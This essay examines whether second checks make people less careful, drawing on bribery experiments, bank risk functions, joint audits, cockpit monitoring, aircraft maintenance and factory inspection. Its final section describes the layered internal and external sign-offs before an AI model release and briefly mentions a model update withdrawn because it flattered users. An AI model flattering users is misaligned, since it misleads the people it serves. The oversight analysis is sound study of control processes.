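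These games are a poor model of most second signatures. In Schikora's game, the client automatically offered the bribe to both officials, and neither could report the other. A dishonest bank clerk has to approach a colleague who may be honest and report the attempt, and that risk could deter more fraud than the signature itself. The experiments show that two people who stand to gain from the same corrupt decision won't restrain each other just because there are two of them. Lambsdorff's statement that the four-eyes principle "does not help in reducing corruption" goes further than that finding.

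The University of Nottingham's *Collaboration may encourage corporate corruption* describes experiments in which pairs lied most when they shared the profits equally, and less when either partner had less to gain. This suggests that the second signatory should not share in what the first stands to earn. Rotating the pairs would also prevent the long partnerships in which Schikora's officials learned to cooperate.

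Even an honest second signatory can be misled. At six retail banks, loan officers rated small businesses that wanted to borrow, and credit officers could correct the ratings. An analysis of 10,568 ratings showed that experienced loan officers inflated the parts that credit officers were least likely to correct. They watched the second check closely and learned where it was weak, rather than becoming careless because of it. A bank that looked only at how often its credit officers made corrections might mistake a low number for a sign of good ratings.

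### Three lines of defence

Large banks apply the same idea to whole departments, in a system called the "three lines of defence". The traders and lenders who take risks form the first line and are responsible for controlling those risks. The risk and compliance departments, the second line, set limits and monitor the first. Internal auditors, the third line, check that the other two are doing their jobs. A bad loan should therefore have to get past one group that aims to make money, another that aims to stay within the rules and a third that aims to report honestly to the board.

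The UK Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, which investigated the industry after the LIBOR interest rate-rigging scandal, concluded in its final report, *Changing Banking for Good*, that the system had given banks a false sense of security. It found that the lines had become blurred, accountability had been diluted, and much of the work had turned into box-ticking. It also found that staff in risk, compliance and audit lacked the standing to challenge colleagues who brought in revenue.

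Only part of this is diluted vigilance. If lenders took less care over a loan because a risk department would review it, they were relying on others as Sagan fears guards do. If a risk manager saw the danger and the head of lending overruled her, she was vigilant but lacked power. The Commission's separate report on the failed bank HBOS contains more evidence of this lack of power. The bank's successive heads of risk lacked experience of the job, had less influence than the lending divisions and knew that their careers would probably continue elsewhere in the bank. A fourth line of people in the same position would not have helped them.

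The Commission relied on documents and testimony, often from people who had a stake in how their part in the crisis was seen. A former director may find it easier to say that everyone relied on the risk department than to admit knowingly approving bad loans. The Commission found strong evidence that responsibility was unclear, but it could not measure how much more carefully lenders would have worked without a risk department. Its best-known remedy, which became law, was to make named senior managers personally responsible for particular parts of a bank.

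### Two audit firms, one opinion

A company's managers prepare its accounts and an external auditor examines them, so the auditor is already a second check. In a joint audit, two independent firms examine the accounts and sign a single opinion. France has long required this of companies that publish group accounts, and Denmark required it of listed companies until 2005.

The two firms in a joint audit usually divide it between them, for example by subsidiary or by type of asset, and each then reviews the other's part. Only the review is a redundant check. A joint audit could therefore do worse than an audit by one firm if the two firms reviewed each other's work superficially, even if neither was careless with its own share.

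Supporters expect a second firm to make it harder for a client to pressure its auditor, since the client would have to win over both firms. This resembles the argument for using the four-eyes principle against bribery, with the advantage that the two firms are competitors with their own reputations to protect. Unlike Schikora's officials, they do not have to share a room, and either may later want to replace the other.

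In the theoretical paper *Do Joint Audits Improve or Impair Audit Quality?*, Deng, Lu, Simunic and Ye challenged the assumption that two firms must be better than one. They modelled auditors who choose how much to spend on gathering evidence. As in Cheng's model of selfish checkers, each auditor benefits from the other's effort. When a large firm audits jointly with a small one, the two may rely on each other so much that their combined evidence is less precise than a single auditor's.

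A simplified example, not their model, shows how this can happen. Suppose evidence costs £1 per unit, and with *E* units the expected damages from a wrong opinion are £100/*E*. A single firm minimises 100/*E* + *E*, so it gathers ten units. If two firms share any damages equally, each expects to lose only £50/*E*, and neither will pay for another unit once they have about seven between them. The expected damages then rise from £10 to about £14. If the smaller firm pays more than the larger one for the same evidence, it gathers none and leaves the work to its partner.

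The result depends on how much each firm stands to lose. If each would lose the full £100/*E*, perhaps because a scandal would hurt its reputation as badly as if it had worked alone, the two would gather ten units between them. The client would pay two firms for evidence that one would have gathered, but the accounts would be no less reliable. Real auditors have to meet professional standards, and inspectors review their files, so a small firm would have to do some work. But the firms would have most room to rely on each other in matters of judgement, such as whether to ask a manager one more awkward question, because inspectors cannot easily tell when such a question has been left out.

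The model is hard to test because outsiders rarely learn whether an audit missed something. Researchers often use abnormal accruals as a proxy. Accruals are the part of a company's profit that has not yet arrived as cash, and they depend partly on managers' estimates. An unusually large amount may mean that the auditor let managers flatter the results, or that the business had an unusual year.

Francis, Richard and Vanstraelen used this measure to compare companies in France by how many of their two auditors belonged to the Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC). Companies with two Big Four auditors had the smallest profit-raising abnormal accruals. This fits the claim that the choice of partner matters, but it cannot show whether two firms are better than one, because every company in the comparison had two. Companies that hire two Big Four firms may also have more cautious managers to begin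 with.

Denmark is a better comparison because companies could drop their second auditor after 2005, and most did. Lesage, Ratzinger-Sakel and Kettunen found that joint audits there cost more than single audits, but found no clear difference in abnormal accruals, a common proxy for audit quality. André, Broye, Pong and Schatt reached a similar conclusion when they compared French companies with British and Italian ones, which had single auditors.

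This is compatible with free riding, but also with simpler explanations. Two firms have to coordinate, which costs money even if both work hard, and the second may add little because the first was already finding most of what an audit can find. The main benefit of a second firm might be stopping a rare fraud at one company in several hundred, and abnormal accruals are too crude a measure to detect that. If joint audits prevented one collapse in ten years, these studies would probably miss it, although shareholders might think the extra fees were well spent.

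The British debate began when the construction company Carillion collapsed in 2018. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) then proposed mandatory joint audits for most of the 350 largest listed companies, with at least one firm in each audit from outside the Big Four. The CMA mainly wanted smaller firms to gain the experience to compete for large audits. It also expected joint liability to give each firm a reason to examine the other's work.

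The CMA had therefore chosen the pairing of large and small firms that worried Deng and colleagues. It answered that both firms would be liable, but the strength of that answer depends on how much of the risk the smaller firm bears. A claim that a Big Four firm would survive could ruin a small firm, which might make the small firm very careful. But if the small firm could pay only a little of the damages, the larger firm would know that it would bear most of the loss anyway, and would have good reason not to rely on its partner. Which effect is stronger depends on how the liability is divided, and a rule that only requires two signatures does not settle that.

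The government preferred what it called a managed shared audit. A smaller firm would audit a meaningful part of the group, such as some of its subsidiaries, while one lead firm remained responsible for the opinion on the whole group. Ministers kept this plan in their 2022 response to a consultation, but Parliament did not pass legislation to require it in the years that followed. A shared audit would give smaller firms the experience the CMA wanted them to have. It would also make clear to the lead firm that it had to answer for the accounts, but it would lack the second independent opinion that joint audits are supposed to provide.

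## Two pilots in one cockpit

An airliner's two pilots divide the work, as the two firms in a joint audit do, but one pilot also has to watch the other fly. The pilot flying controls the aircraft's path. The pilot monitoring tracks its position, speed and systems, and speaks up if the pilot flying makes a mistake. The captain, who is in command, and the first officer commonly swap these roles from one flight to the next.

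Much of the monitoring follows a script. *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit* (Dismukes and Berman, 2010), a study for NASA, describes how pilots run a typical checklist. The monitoring pilot reads out "landing gear", the flying pilot looks at the lights and answers "down, three green", and then the monitoring pilot looks too. The monitoring pilot must also make callouts, set phrases spoken at particular moments, such as when the aircraft is 1,000 feet from the altitude where it should level off. Pointing out a colleague's mistake, which pilots call challenging, is harder to script.

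Airlines used to call the monitoring pilot the "pilot not flying", a title that left out the job of monitoring. Pilots often have to monitor while entering data or talking on the radio, and Dismukes and Berman think this can lead them to treat monitoring as a secondary task. In 2003 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) added monitoring to its guidance on standard procedures. Many airlines then changed the title and wrote at least some of the monitoring duties into their manuals.

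### Accidents in which nobody objected

*A Review of Flightcrew-Involved, Major Accidents of U.S. Air Carriers* (1994), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), analysed 37 accidents from 1978 to 1990 that the NTSB had blamed at least partly on the crew. It identified 302 errors, of which 70 were failures to monitor or challenge, meaning that one crew member made a mistake and another did not notice or did not object. These failures occurred in 31 of the 37 accidents. In 53 of the 70, the mistake that went unnoticed or unchallenged was one the NTSB had named as a cause of the accident.

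In 17 of the accidents, the captain made a poor decision and the first officer did not challenge it. Often the captain failed to abandon a landing. A first officer can easily point out that the captain has forgotten a switch. Objecting to something the captain has not done yet is harder, because there may be no obvious moment to speak and the captain may be about to act. The first officer may also worry that questioning a decision will look like questioning the captain's authority. Of the 32 first officers whose experience the NTSB could establish, 53% were in their first year as a first officer at their airline.

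The NTSB could not tell from its records whether the silent crew members had missed the mistakes or had noticed them and said nothing. Diluted vigilance could explain only the mistakes they missed.

The figure of 31 accidents out of 37 also cannot show how often monitoring works, because a study of accidents leaves out the flights on which somebody spoke up in time. If crews made 10,000 dangerous errors and monitoring pilots caught 9,900 of them, any accidents would come from the other 100, and investigators would find a monitoring failure in every accident. They would find the same if monitoring pilots caught only half the errors.

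The captain was flying in more than 80% of the accidents, compared with about half of normal flights, which could mean that first officers monitor less well than captains. But captains may also choose to take the controls in bad weather, when accidents are more likely, and the NTSB drew no conclusion from the difference.

### Sixty ordinary flights

Ben Berman, an airline pilot, watched 60 normal flights from the spare seat in the cockpit between 2005 and 2008. He noted every departure from the airline's procedures that he could see, however small, and whether anyone corrected it. He recorded 899 deviations, about 15 per flight. He and Dismukes estimate that pilots probably deviated in well under 1% of their opportunities, since each flight has so many. But pilots or others, such as air traffic controllers, corrected only 18% of the deviations.

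The 18% makes monitoring look worse than it is, because many of the deviations were trivial. Dismukes and Berman traced the consequences on 31 of the flights and found that 89% of deviations had no visible effect. The share that someone corrected varied greatly by type of deviation. Dismukes and Berman also cite another study of real flights, in which crews caught 36% of errors, and a simulator study in which they caught 63%.

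| Deviation | Number seen | Number corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Not starting a checklist | 13 | 10 |
| Wrong setting on the autopilot's control panel | 18 | 14 |
| Poor coordination with air traffic control | 33 | 25 |
| Aircraft system set wrongly | 62 | 32 |
| Callout late or missing | 211 | 12 |
| Required verification left out | 113 | 1 |

People caught most of the mistakes that had obvious results, such as a wrong autopilot setting. They almost never caught a missing check, probably because nothing happens when a pilot doesn't check something that is already correct. For the same reason, a pilot who monitors badly may go years without finding out, whereas the aircraft reacts at once to bad handling.

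The callout due 1,000 feet before levelling off was late or missing about a third of the time. The aircraft sounds a chime at that point, and pilots often spoke only after hearing it. If the crew has set the wrong altitude, the chime may not sound, and a pilot who waits for it will not give a warning either. Pilots seem to rely on the chime, although they also have only a few seconds to make the call, often while doing something else.

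Pilots sometimes turned two checks into one. For many stages of flight, a pilot first sets switches from memory and then uses a checklist to confirm the most important ones. On 48 occasions a pilot skipped the first step and set the switches while reading the checklist. On 43 occasions a pilot answered a checklist item without looking, or called an item correct when it was not. Some of these pilots may have been relying on their memory of setting the switch a moment before. Dismukes and Berman warn that such memories are unreliable, because a pilot who has set the same switch on hundreds of flights can confuse today's flight with an earlier one.

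They also describe a fatal case from August 2005. A Helios Airways Boeing 737 took off from Cyprus with its cabin pressure control in the manual position, probably because maintenance staff had left it there. The pilots missed it when they set up the cockpit and again on two checklists. They then misread the warning horn and passed out from lack of oxygen, and all 121 people on board died. Pilots who have found a switch in the right place on every previous flight can look at it and see what they expect, so reliance on the earlier checks may not be the only explanation for the missed setting.

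Captains who were monitoring caught 28% of the first officer's deviations, while first officers caught only 12% of the captain's. First officers may trust a captain too much to watch closely, or they may notice just as much but say less. Dismukes and Berman cite simulator research in which first officers tended to hint at a problem while captains gave commands. When the researchers asked pilots of either rank why they had not challenged a mistake, the most common answer was that they had noticed it but thought it too minor to mention, and the next most common was that they had not noticed it.

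Crews on their first day together made 18.6 deviations per flight, compared with 13.9 for other crews. The NTSB knew whether the crew was on its first day together in 15 accidents, and in 11 of them it was. Getting to know a colleague may therefore improve coordination more than it encourages complacency, at least over a few days. This is only indirect evidence about vigilance, since pilots can make fewer mistakes without checking each other more carefully.

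### Two people and an unreliable machine

Berman could not compare pairs with lone pilots, because airliners do not fly with only one pilot. Skitka and colleagues made that comparison in a laboratory in *Automation bias and errors* (2000), to test whether two people resist automation bias better than one. Automation bias is the habit of accepting a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. Linda Skitka gives the details in *Automation*, a report to NASA.

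The participants were 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, and pressed buttons when the aircraft passed a marker on a map or when a gauge entered its red zone. A computerised aid announced most of these events. The researchers told participants that the aid could be wrong but that the map and gauges never were. The aid failed to announce six events, which participants could miss (errors of omission), and gave six false instructions, which they could obey (errors of commission).

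On average, participants missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and obeyed 3.25 of the six false instructions. Adding a second person made no detectable difference to either figure. If two equally attentive people had missed events independently, a pair would have missed only about 0.6 of the six. The experiment was large enough that a gain of that size would almost certainly have been detected, but a much smaller one might not have been.

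The result does not prove that people relied on their partners. Only the "pilot" could press the buttons, and the "co-pilot", who was also supposed to watch for events, had 75 multiplication problems to work on. A co-pilot might have been too busy to notice an event, or might have noticed it and not spoken up. Skitka counted only the errors each crew made, whereas the Berlin experiments could detect reliance on a partner because they recorded how often each person checked.

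Reliance on the machine is a simpler explanation. In another experiment, Skitka gave 80 students the same tasks to do alone, half of them with the aid. Those with the aid missed 2.4 of the six unannounced events, while those without it missed only 0.2. People who said that the aid had let them offload responsibility made more errors of both kinds. A second person who trusts the same aid adds little protection, much as a second nurse adds little if both nurses misread the same label. (Taking the aid away would not have been the answer, since people who had it responded correctly to 89 of the 100 events overall, compared with 84 for those who did not.)

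In a companion study published in 2001, Kathleen Mosier and colleagues tested professional pilots in a flight simulator. According to Skitka, automation bias remained a problem for them too. But all the pilots worked in pairs, so the study could not show whether a pilot working alone would have done worse.

### Asiana flight 214

On 6 July 2013, an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 approached San Francisco too low and too slowly, and hit the seawall in front of the runway. Three passengers died. The pilot flying was an experienced captain who was still learning to fly the 777. An instructor on his first trip in that role was monitoring him, and a relief first officer sat behind them.

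The aircraft had earlier been too high. The pilot flying selected an autopilot mode that would have made it climb, then disconnected the autopilot and reduced engine power to idle. The autothrottle normally adjusts power to hold a chosen speed, but these actions left it in a mode that did not. The speed fell well below the target. The pilots noticed the problem about 200 feet above the ground, and by the time they tried to abandon the landing, they were too low to succeed.

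Both pilots at the controls believed the autothrottle was maintaining their speed. US investigators partly blamed the system's complexity and how Boeing's manuals and Asiana's training had explained it. A pilot flying alone with the same belief might also have stopped watching the speed. Similarly, all three people who approved Citibank's Revlon payment misunderstood the same software.

The pilots may have relied on each other as well. The instructor could have assumed that a captain with thousands of hours on other airliners would watch his speed, and the trainee could have assumed that an instructor would catch his mistakes. This is hard to establish from a cockpit recording, which captures what pilots say but not where they look or what they expect of each other. The crew had also flown overnight from Seoul, and the investigators listed fatigue among the contributing factors.

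The instructor was the senior pilot, so reluctance to challenge a senior colleague cannot explain why he failed to monitor the speed. It may explain some of the delay in abandoning the landing, since the trainee told investigators he had thought of that decision as the instructor's. The relief first officer warned more than once that the aircraft was descending too fast, but his warnings did not correct the mistaken belief about the autothrottle.

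### Duties, callouts and practice

Dismukes and Berman recommend that airlines spell out what the monitoring pilot must check and when to challenge. They also suggest requiring callouts that give the size of a problem, such as "20 knots fast". A number gives an overloaded flying pilot something specific to correct, and a first officer may find it easier to state a number than to tell a captain that the approach is going badly. Berman heard no such callouts on any of the 60 flights, though the airlines did not require them.

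Crews do not always follow rules that require a callout. Airlines set a height, usually 1,000 or 500 feet, by which the aircraft must have the right speed, path and settings for landing. If it does not, the monitoring pilot must say so and the crew must abandon the landing. Berman saw nine aircraft reach that height outside the limits. One crew abandoned the landing, and the other eight continued and got within limits before touching down, the last at 200 feet. Dismukes and Berman suspect that some airlines officially insist on the rule but also press pilots to save fuel and arrive on time. If so, pilots may learn to treat the callout as a formality.

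Written duties may still be useful. Berman did not watch the same airlines before they adopted the duties, so the crews might have done worse without them.

The NTSB proposed simulator sessions in which the flying pilot makes a mistake on purpose, so that the monitoring pilot can practise catching it and deciding how to raise it. It accepted that pilots might pick up bad habits from making deliberate errors, but thought the benefits outweighed the risk. It also wanted airlines to repeat their training in teamwork, known as crew resource management. It cited an FAA document on research by NASA and the FAA, which found that pilots' attitudes improved after an initial course but tended to slip back without regular reinforcement. Better attitudes do not necessarily mean that pilots catch more errors, so this research did not test whether the training achieved its main purpose.

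Skitka's experiment is a more direct test, although it used students. Before the flights, some participants heard that they could verify the aid's instructions, some heard that they must, and a third group also heard about automation bias and the errors it causes. Those who learned about the bias obeyed 2.6 of the six false instructions, compared with 3.8 among those who heard only that they could verify. Telling people that they must verify did not detectably help, and neither did displaying the word "Verify" with every instruction. None of the training reduced the number of events participants missed when the aid stayed silent. An airline could therefore expect a rule such as "always cross-check" to have little effect by itself, and might do better to explain how experienced people come to miss things.

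### What would go if one pilot left

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has managed research into whether large airliners could fly with fewer pilots. One proposal would leave a single pilot at the controls for part of the flight, and another would have only one pilot on board. *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch, 2025) describes the project's simulator experiments, and *Final report on risk assessments for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, June 2025) presents its final assessment of the risks. The project concluded that, with today's cockpits, equivalent safety "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated" for flights with only one pilot on board, according to AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025). African Pilot's *Single pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now* quotes a similar conclusion about having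 one pilot at the controls for part of the flight.

The headline of AFM.aero's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns* (2025) goes further than the EASA findings. The researchers could not show that one pilot was as safe as two, which is different from measuring how much less safe one pilot would be. AFM.aero lists the risks that current technology could not adequately reduce: pilot incapacitation, fatigue, drowsiness and the lack of cross-checking. Only cross-checking is a redundant check. A second pilot who never caught a mistake could still take over from a colleague who fell ill, so the findings are stronger evidence for having two pilots than for the quality of their monitoring.

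In Berman's observations, the other pilot caught about 100 of the 899 deviations, while the pilot who had made the mistake caught only about 27. By this rough measure, a lone pilot would have to catch nearly five times as many of their own mistakes to correct the same number. Some of this gap would disappear, because a lone pilot could not make coordination mistakes and would eventually notice some errors that a colleague now points out first. A pilot who knew that nobody else was watching might also check more carefully, but would have to do so while doing both pilots' work.

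## Duplicate inspections in aircraft maintenance and factories

Pilots can test the controls before take-off, but they cannot see whether a mechanic has set a cable inside the tail correctly. Aviation regulators therefore require a second person to inspect certain maintenance jobs before the aircraft flies again.

In the United States these jobs are called required inspection items. Each airline's list must include any work that could endanger the aircraft if done badly. The current rule, eCFR's *Required inspection personnel*, requires the inspector to be trained, qualified and authorised for the job, to work under an inspection unit, and not to have done the work being inspected. This separation is meant to stop people from approving their own mistakes. In February 1983 a Transwestern Airlines plane lost control of its elevator, the hinged surface on the tail that tips the nose up or down,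 because the maintenance department had used an unsecured bolt of the wrong type. The NTSB found that the inspection department had missed the bolt and that the airline had failed to keep maintenance and inspection separate.

European rules cover "critical maintenance tasks", in which a mistake could directly endanger the flight. After such a task, the maintenance company must use a method of catching errors, usually an independent inspection. Under EASA's guidance, the person who did or supervised the work is responsible for it, and a different qualified person inspects it. If unforeseen circumstances leave only one qualified person available, that person may reinspect the work alone. The UK kept this system when it left the EU. Older British rules had already required two qualified people to inspect flight controls in turn.

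### The inspector who was also the trainer

On 8 January 2003, Air Midwest flight 5481 pitched up out of control after taking off from Charlotte, North Carolina, and crashed into a hangar, killing all 21 people on board. NTSB's *Loss of Pitch Control During Takeoff* (2004) traces part of the cause to maintenance in Huntington, West Virginia, two nights earlier. A mechanic found that the cables controlling the elevator were too loose. He had adjusted flight controls on other aircraft, but never on this type, the Beech 1900D. The inspector on duty was training him in the task, but was also training another mechanic that night and had an engine to inspect.

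The manual had no separate procedure for adjusting cable tension. The mechanic was supposed to follow the whole procedure for setting up the elevator controls, but he and the inspector thought much of it applied only to replacing a cable. They discussed which steps to leave out, and the mechanic skipped nine that he should have done.

One of the nine would probably have exposed the mistake he then made. To calibrate the flight data recorder, he would have had to move the elevator to eight set positions, starting at 14 degrees down. After his adjustment the elevator could move only about 7 degrees down, so he could not have reached the first position. The inspector later said he did not think the aircraft had a flight data recorder, although its wiring and sensor were in the area where they were working.

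The inspector left the mechanic to adjust the cables alone because he thought the mechanic was experienced enough to need little supervision. When he returned, he moved the elevator by hand and judged that its travel was within limits, which the NTSB concluded was impossible. He then stamped the record. The aircraft made nine flights without trouble. On the tenth it was overweight and tail-heavy, so the pilots needed more nose-down control than the elevator could provide. According to the NTSB, neither the loading nor the faulty adjustment would have caused the accident alone.

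The inspector relied on the mechanic's experience when deciding how closely to supervise him. It is less clear whether he also relied on the mechanic during the final inspection. The inspector did look at the elevator, but he misjudged it. He had already agreed to the shortcut, so he was unlikely to notice that any work was missing. This is an unusually strong form of primed check, because the inspector had helped decide what the job consisted of.

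The FAA investigated the inspector for training the mechanic and found no violation, since the rule excluded only the person who had done the work. The NTSB concluded that an inspector who trains someone on a task cannot inspect that task independently, and asked the FAA to prohibit such inspections. The rule still excludes only the person who performed the work. Under the European guidance, a trainer who supervised the job would count as responsible for it, so somebody else would have to inspect it.

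However, a different inspector might not have helped. The inspector told investigators that staff had also skipped parts of the procedure in earlier cable adjustments, so a colleague from the same station could easily have accepted the same shortcut. The NTSB therefore also recommended a functional check at the end of such work. One person pushes the control wheel fully forward and pulls it fully back while another stands at the tail and measures how far the elevator moves. Anyone who reads 7 degrees where the manual requires at least 14 can see that something is wrong without knowing which steps the mechanic skipped. The manufacturer added such a check to its procedure a month after the accident.

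Air Midwest's manual made the foreman responsible for training mechanics, which should have kept training separate from inspection. But the inspector that night was normally the foreman and was filling in for an absent colleague. An audit two months earlier had found that the station needed two foremen and two inspectors but had only one of each. The airline had no employees of its own in the hangar during the night shift, because one contractor supplied the inspector and another the mechanics. US airlines must now meet the conditions in eCFR's *Contract maintenance* before they contract out required inspection items.

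An incident in October 2003 on another Beech 1900D exposed a different weakness. A CommutAir mechanic removed the elevator trim wheel to reach another part, did not record the removal, and reinstalled the wheel incorrectly. Neither he nor the inspector did the functional test that the FAA required by then. The inspector said he had not known that the work involved the trim system.

### The door plug that nobody inspected

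The same gap at Boeing had more serious consequences. On 5 January 2024 a panel blew out of the side of an Alaska Airlines 737-9 as it climbed through about 14,800 feet, and eight people suffered minor injuries. The panel was a door plug, which fills the space for an exit door that an airline does not need. The NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug* (2025) found that the four bolts meant to stop the plug from sliding upwards were already missing when Boeing delivered the aircraft.

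Boeing workers had opened the plug in September 2023 so that staff from the supplier Spirit AeroSystems could replace five damaged rivets beside it. Boeing's rules required a removal record whenever someone disturbed a part that had already passed inspection. The record would have cancelled the earlier approval, listed the steps needed to restore the part, and required a new quality inspection. Nobody created one, so the company's system still showed the plug as approved. Someone closed it without reinstalling the bolts on the evening of 19 September, when nobody from the door team was on duty.

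An inspector gave final approval to the rivet work the next day. She told the NTSB that this meant checking that every step had been signed off, not looking at the aircraft. By then the interior wall panels covered the plug, so she could not have seen the missing bolts anyway. She followed the procedure, and there is no sign that other checks made her less careful.

Earlier in the same repair, on 6 September, a contract mechanic for Spirit and a contract inspector both recorded that the rivets had been replaced. Boeing's quality staff looked at the work and found that somebody had only painted over them. Spirit said that the mechanic had confused the aircraft with another one. The contract inspector's signature added nothing in this case, and he may have trusted the mechanic or not looked.

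On the evening the plug was closed, Boeing employees exchanged text messages about restoring the interior, and one sent a photograph in which three of the four bolt positions were visible and empty. Nobody in the conversation had been asked to check the plug. They may have assumed that the door team had dealt with it, or they may not have known what a finished plug looked like. The NTSB never identified the people who opened and closed the plug, so we cannot know whether they were counting on someone else to finish the job.

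Adding inspectors does little to catch faults that never reach an inspector. Suppose workers create the removal record 90% of the time, and an inspector who receives one finds 95% of mistakes. The system then finds about 86% of all mistakes. A second inspector whose misses were independent of the first's would find almost all the mistakes the first one missed, but the total would still be just under 90%. It could be lower, because a worker who does not know a job well may be more likely to forget both the paperwork and the bolts.

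Most of the door team were unfamiliar with opening and closing door plugs. The most experienced member, who believed he was the only one proficient with every type of door, was on leave when his colleagues opened and closed this one. Boeing found 62 properly documented openings or removals of door plugs since 2018, but the number of undocumented ones is unknown. The instructions for removing parts had caused compliance problems for at least ten years, and the NTSB blamed Boeing mainly for inadequate training, guidance and oversight.

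### What a pair's score can tell a factory

Factory inspectors see far more items than aircraft inspectors do, so factories can measure how much a second inspection adds. Factories also have to decide what to do when two inspectors disagree, which is the subject of *The Two-Inspector Problem* (1986) by Colin Drury, Mark Karwan and D. R. Vanderwarker.

Letting either inspector reject an item causes more false alarms, as does letting either radiologist recall a woman after a mammogram. A factory can instead reject an item only when both inspectors object. If each independently finds 80% of faulty items and wrongly rejects 5% of good ones, this rule keeps almost every good item but catches only 64% of the faulty ones, compared with 96% if one objection is enough. Which rule is better depends on how serious a missed fault would be.

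Real inspectors tend to miss the same faults, such as a faint scratch or a crack in an awkward corner. If each misses a share *m* of the faults, the share that both miss is

*m*² + *ρm*(1 − *m*),

where *ρ* is the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if the inspectors always miss the same faults. With *m* at 20% and *ρ* at 0.3, the pair misses about 9% of faults. That is more than twice the 4% that independence predicts, but less than half of what one inspector misses.

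Shared misses can also mislead a factory that uses its inspectors to estimate how many faults remain. Engineers can estimate the total by multiplying the two inspectors' fault counts together and dividing by the number of faults that both found, which works if the misses are independent. Suppose the pair just described inspects a product with 100 faults. Each inspector finds 80, and both find about 69 of the same ones, so the estimate is 93 faults. Together they have found 91, so the factory would conclude that about two faults were left, when there were about nine.

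The pairs that researchers measured in Berlin and in hospitals usually found more than a single person would, but less than they would have if each person's misses were independent of the other's. The blinded letter search is the main exception.

A pair's detection rate does not show why the pair fell short. In the Australian simulation, nurses found 66% of the planted errors alone and 78% in pairs. We would expect 78% if each nurse stayed as careful as before and the correlation between their misses was about 0.47. The same figure would result if their misses were independent and each nurse's detection rate fell to 53%. In the first case, the hospital should make the two checks less alike, for example by giving the second nurse a different source of information. In the second, it should find out why nurses are less careful in pairs. To tell the cases apart, a manager needs each person's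 detection rate, alone and in a pair, on items with known faults.

### Deming's objection to inspecting twice

W. Edwards Deming, an American statistician who influenced Japanese manufacturing after the Second World War, argued in *Out of the Crisis* (1986) that 200% inspection, in which two people inspect every item, is usually less reliable than 100% inspection. He wrote that dividing responsibility leaves nobody responsible, because each inspector depends on the other to do the job.

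Deming offered the claim as a general lesson from his consulting work, without measurements of inspectors working alone and in pairs. For a pair to do worse than one inspector, the loss of care would have to be very large. If inspectors find 80% of the faults alone and their misses are independent, each would have to find less than about 55% in a pair. Some pairs may be that careless, but the Berlin pairs generally did at least as well as one person, so Deming's claim is better treated as a warning about badly run inspections than as a rule.

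Deming had a stronger argument that does not depend on loafing. Inspection comes too late, because the factory has already paid to make the faulty item and must then repair it or throw it away. He thought that a company that relied on routine inspection was planning to make defects, and that it would do better to improve the process.

He also gave a rule for deciding when to inspect parts. Let *k*₁ be the cost of inspecting one part and *k*₂ the cost of fixing the problem when a bad part gets into the finished product. Inspecting no parts is cheapest if the share of bad parts is reliably below *k*₁/*k*₂, and inspecting all of them is cheapest if the share is reliably above it.

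The same reasoning shows why a second inspection often costs more than it saves, even if both inspectors are conscientious. Suppose it costs £0.50 to inspect a part and £100 to deal with a bad one later, so inspection is worth the money only if more than one part in 200 is bad. If 2% of the parts are bad, inspecting 100 of them costs £50, and an inspector who finds 90% of the faults saves £180. That leaves only 0.2% of the parts bad, so a second inspection would cost another £50 and save at most £20.

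The costs and benefits of inspection are different for an elevator cable, because a single missed fault can kill everyone on board. Deming accepted that some work needs full inspection because mistakes are inevitable but intolerable. His examples were bank paperwork and the manufacture of complicated integrated circuits.

### Preventing the fault instead

Manufacturers can do without repeat inspection when they can control the causes of faults. One method is the control chart, which Deming promoted. Workers measure a few items at regular intervals, plot the results, and stop to look for a cause when the results fall outside the process's normal range. This works when a machine repeats the same operation thousands of times and the measurements show that the process is getting worse before it has made many faulty items.

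Another method makes a mistake impossible or immediately obvious. The Japanese engineer Shigeo Shingo described a factory where workers assembling a small switch sometimes left out one of its two springs, even after being told to be careful. He had them put two springs in a dish before assembling each switch. If a spring was still in the dish at the end, the worker knew the switch was incomplete. Workers could find the mistake themselves, without relying on a second inspector.

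Shingo's approach suits the door plug better than control charts, which would not have helped because workers opened these plugs too rarely for anyone to track the results. In August 2024 Boeing's head of quality told an NTSB hearing that the company was working on a design change that would prevent workers from closing the plug fully until it was secure. If a worker forgot the bolts, the plug would then not shut fully, whether or not anyone had recorded its removal.

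## Successive sign-offs before an AI model is released

An AI model, unlike an aircraft bolt, has no manual describing everything it should do in every conversation, so its developer tests it in many ways and then asks several groups of people whether the results are good enough. Most of these groups work from what earlier ones reported, so they may be tempted to look less carefully. OpenAI's published accounts of two releases help to show whether they do. One is GPT-6 Astra, which it launched in September 2026, and the other is an update to GPT-4o that it withdrew in April 2025 because the model flattered users.

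### Who approved GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets rules for models that could contribute to severe harm. A model that reaches the "High" threshold in an area such as cyberattacks must have sufficient safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" must also have them during development. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in its model Astra. It then delayed parts of the model's development and release. By 1 September, when it published *Path to Astra*, it had concluded that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were sufficient. It released the model two days later.

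OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for the launch, covers most of the layers in the table. An earlier OpenAI update on its voluntary commitments (2025) describes the board committee's power to delay a release.

| Layer | Who judges | What they know of earlier results | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | OpenAI, often with another AI model as grader | Little, since these tests start early | Yes for some: Astra had to pass tests of its alignment (whether it behaves as intended) before staff could use it |
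| Internal red team, which attacks the model to find its faults | OpenAI staff and automated attackers | They repeat attacks found in earlier testing | OpenAI does not say |
| Outside testers | The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular, Gray Swan and four unnamed organisations | OpenAI does not say whether they saw its own results | OpenAI mentions none |
| Safety Advisory Group | Leaders from across OpenAI | They draw on an internal Safeguards Report | No, they make recommendations |
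| Leadership | OpenAI names nobody | They receive the group's recommendation | Yes |
| The board's Safety and Security Committee | Board members | They oversee leadership's decisions | Yes, they can delay a release |

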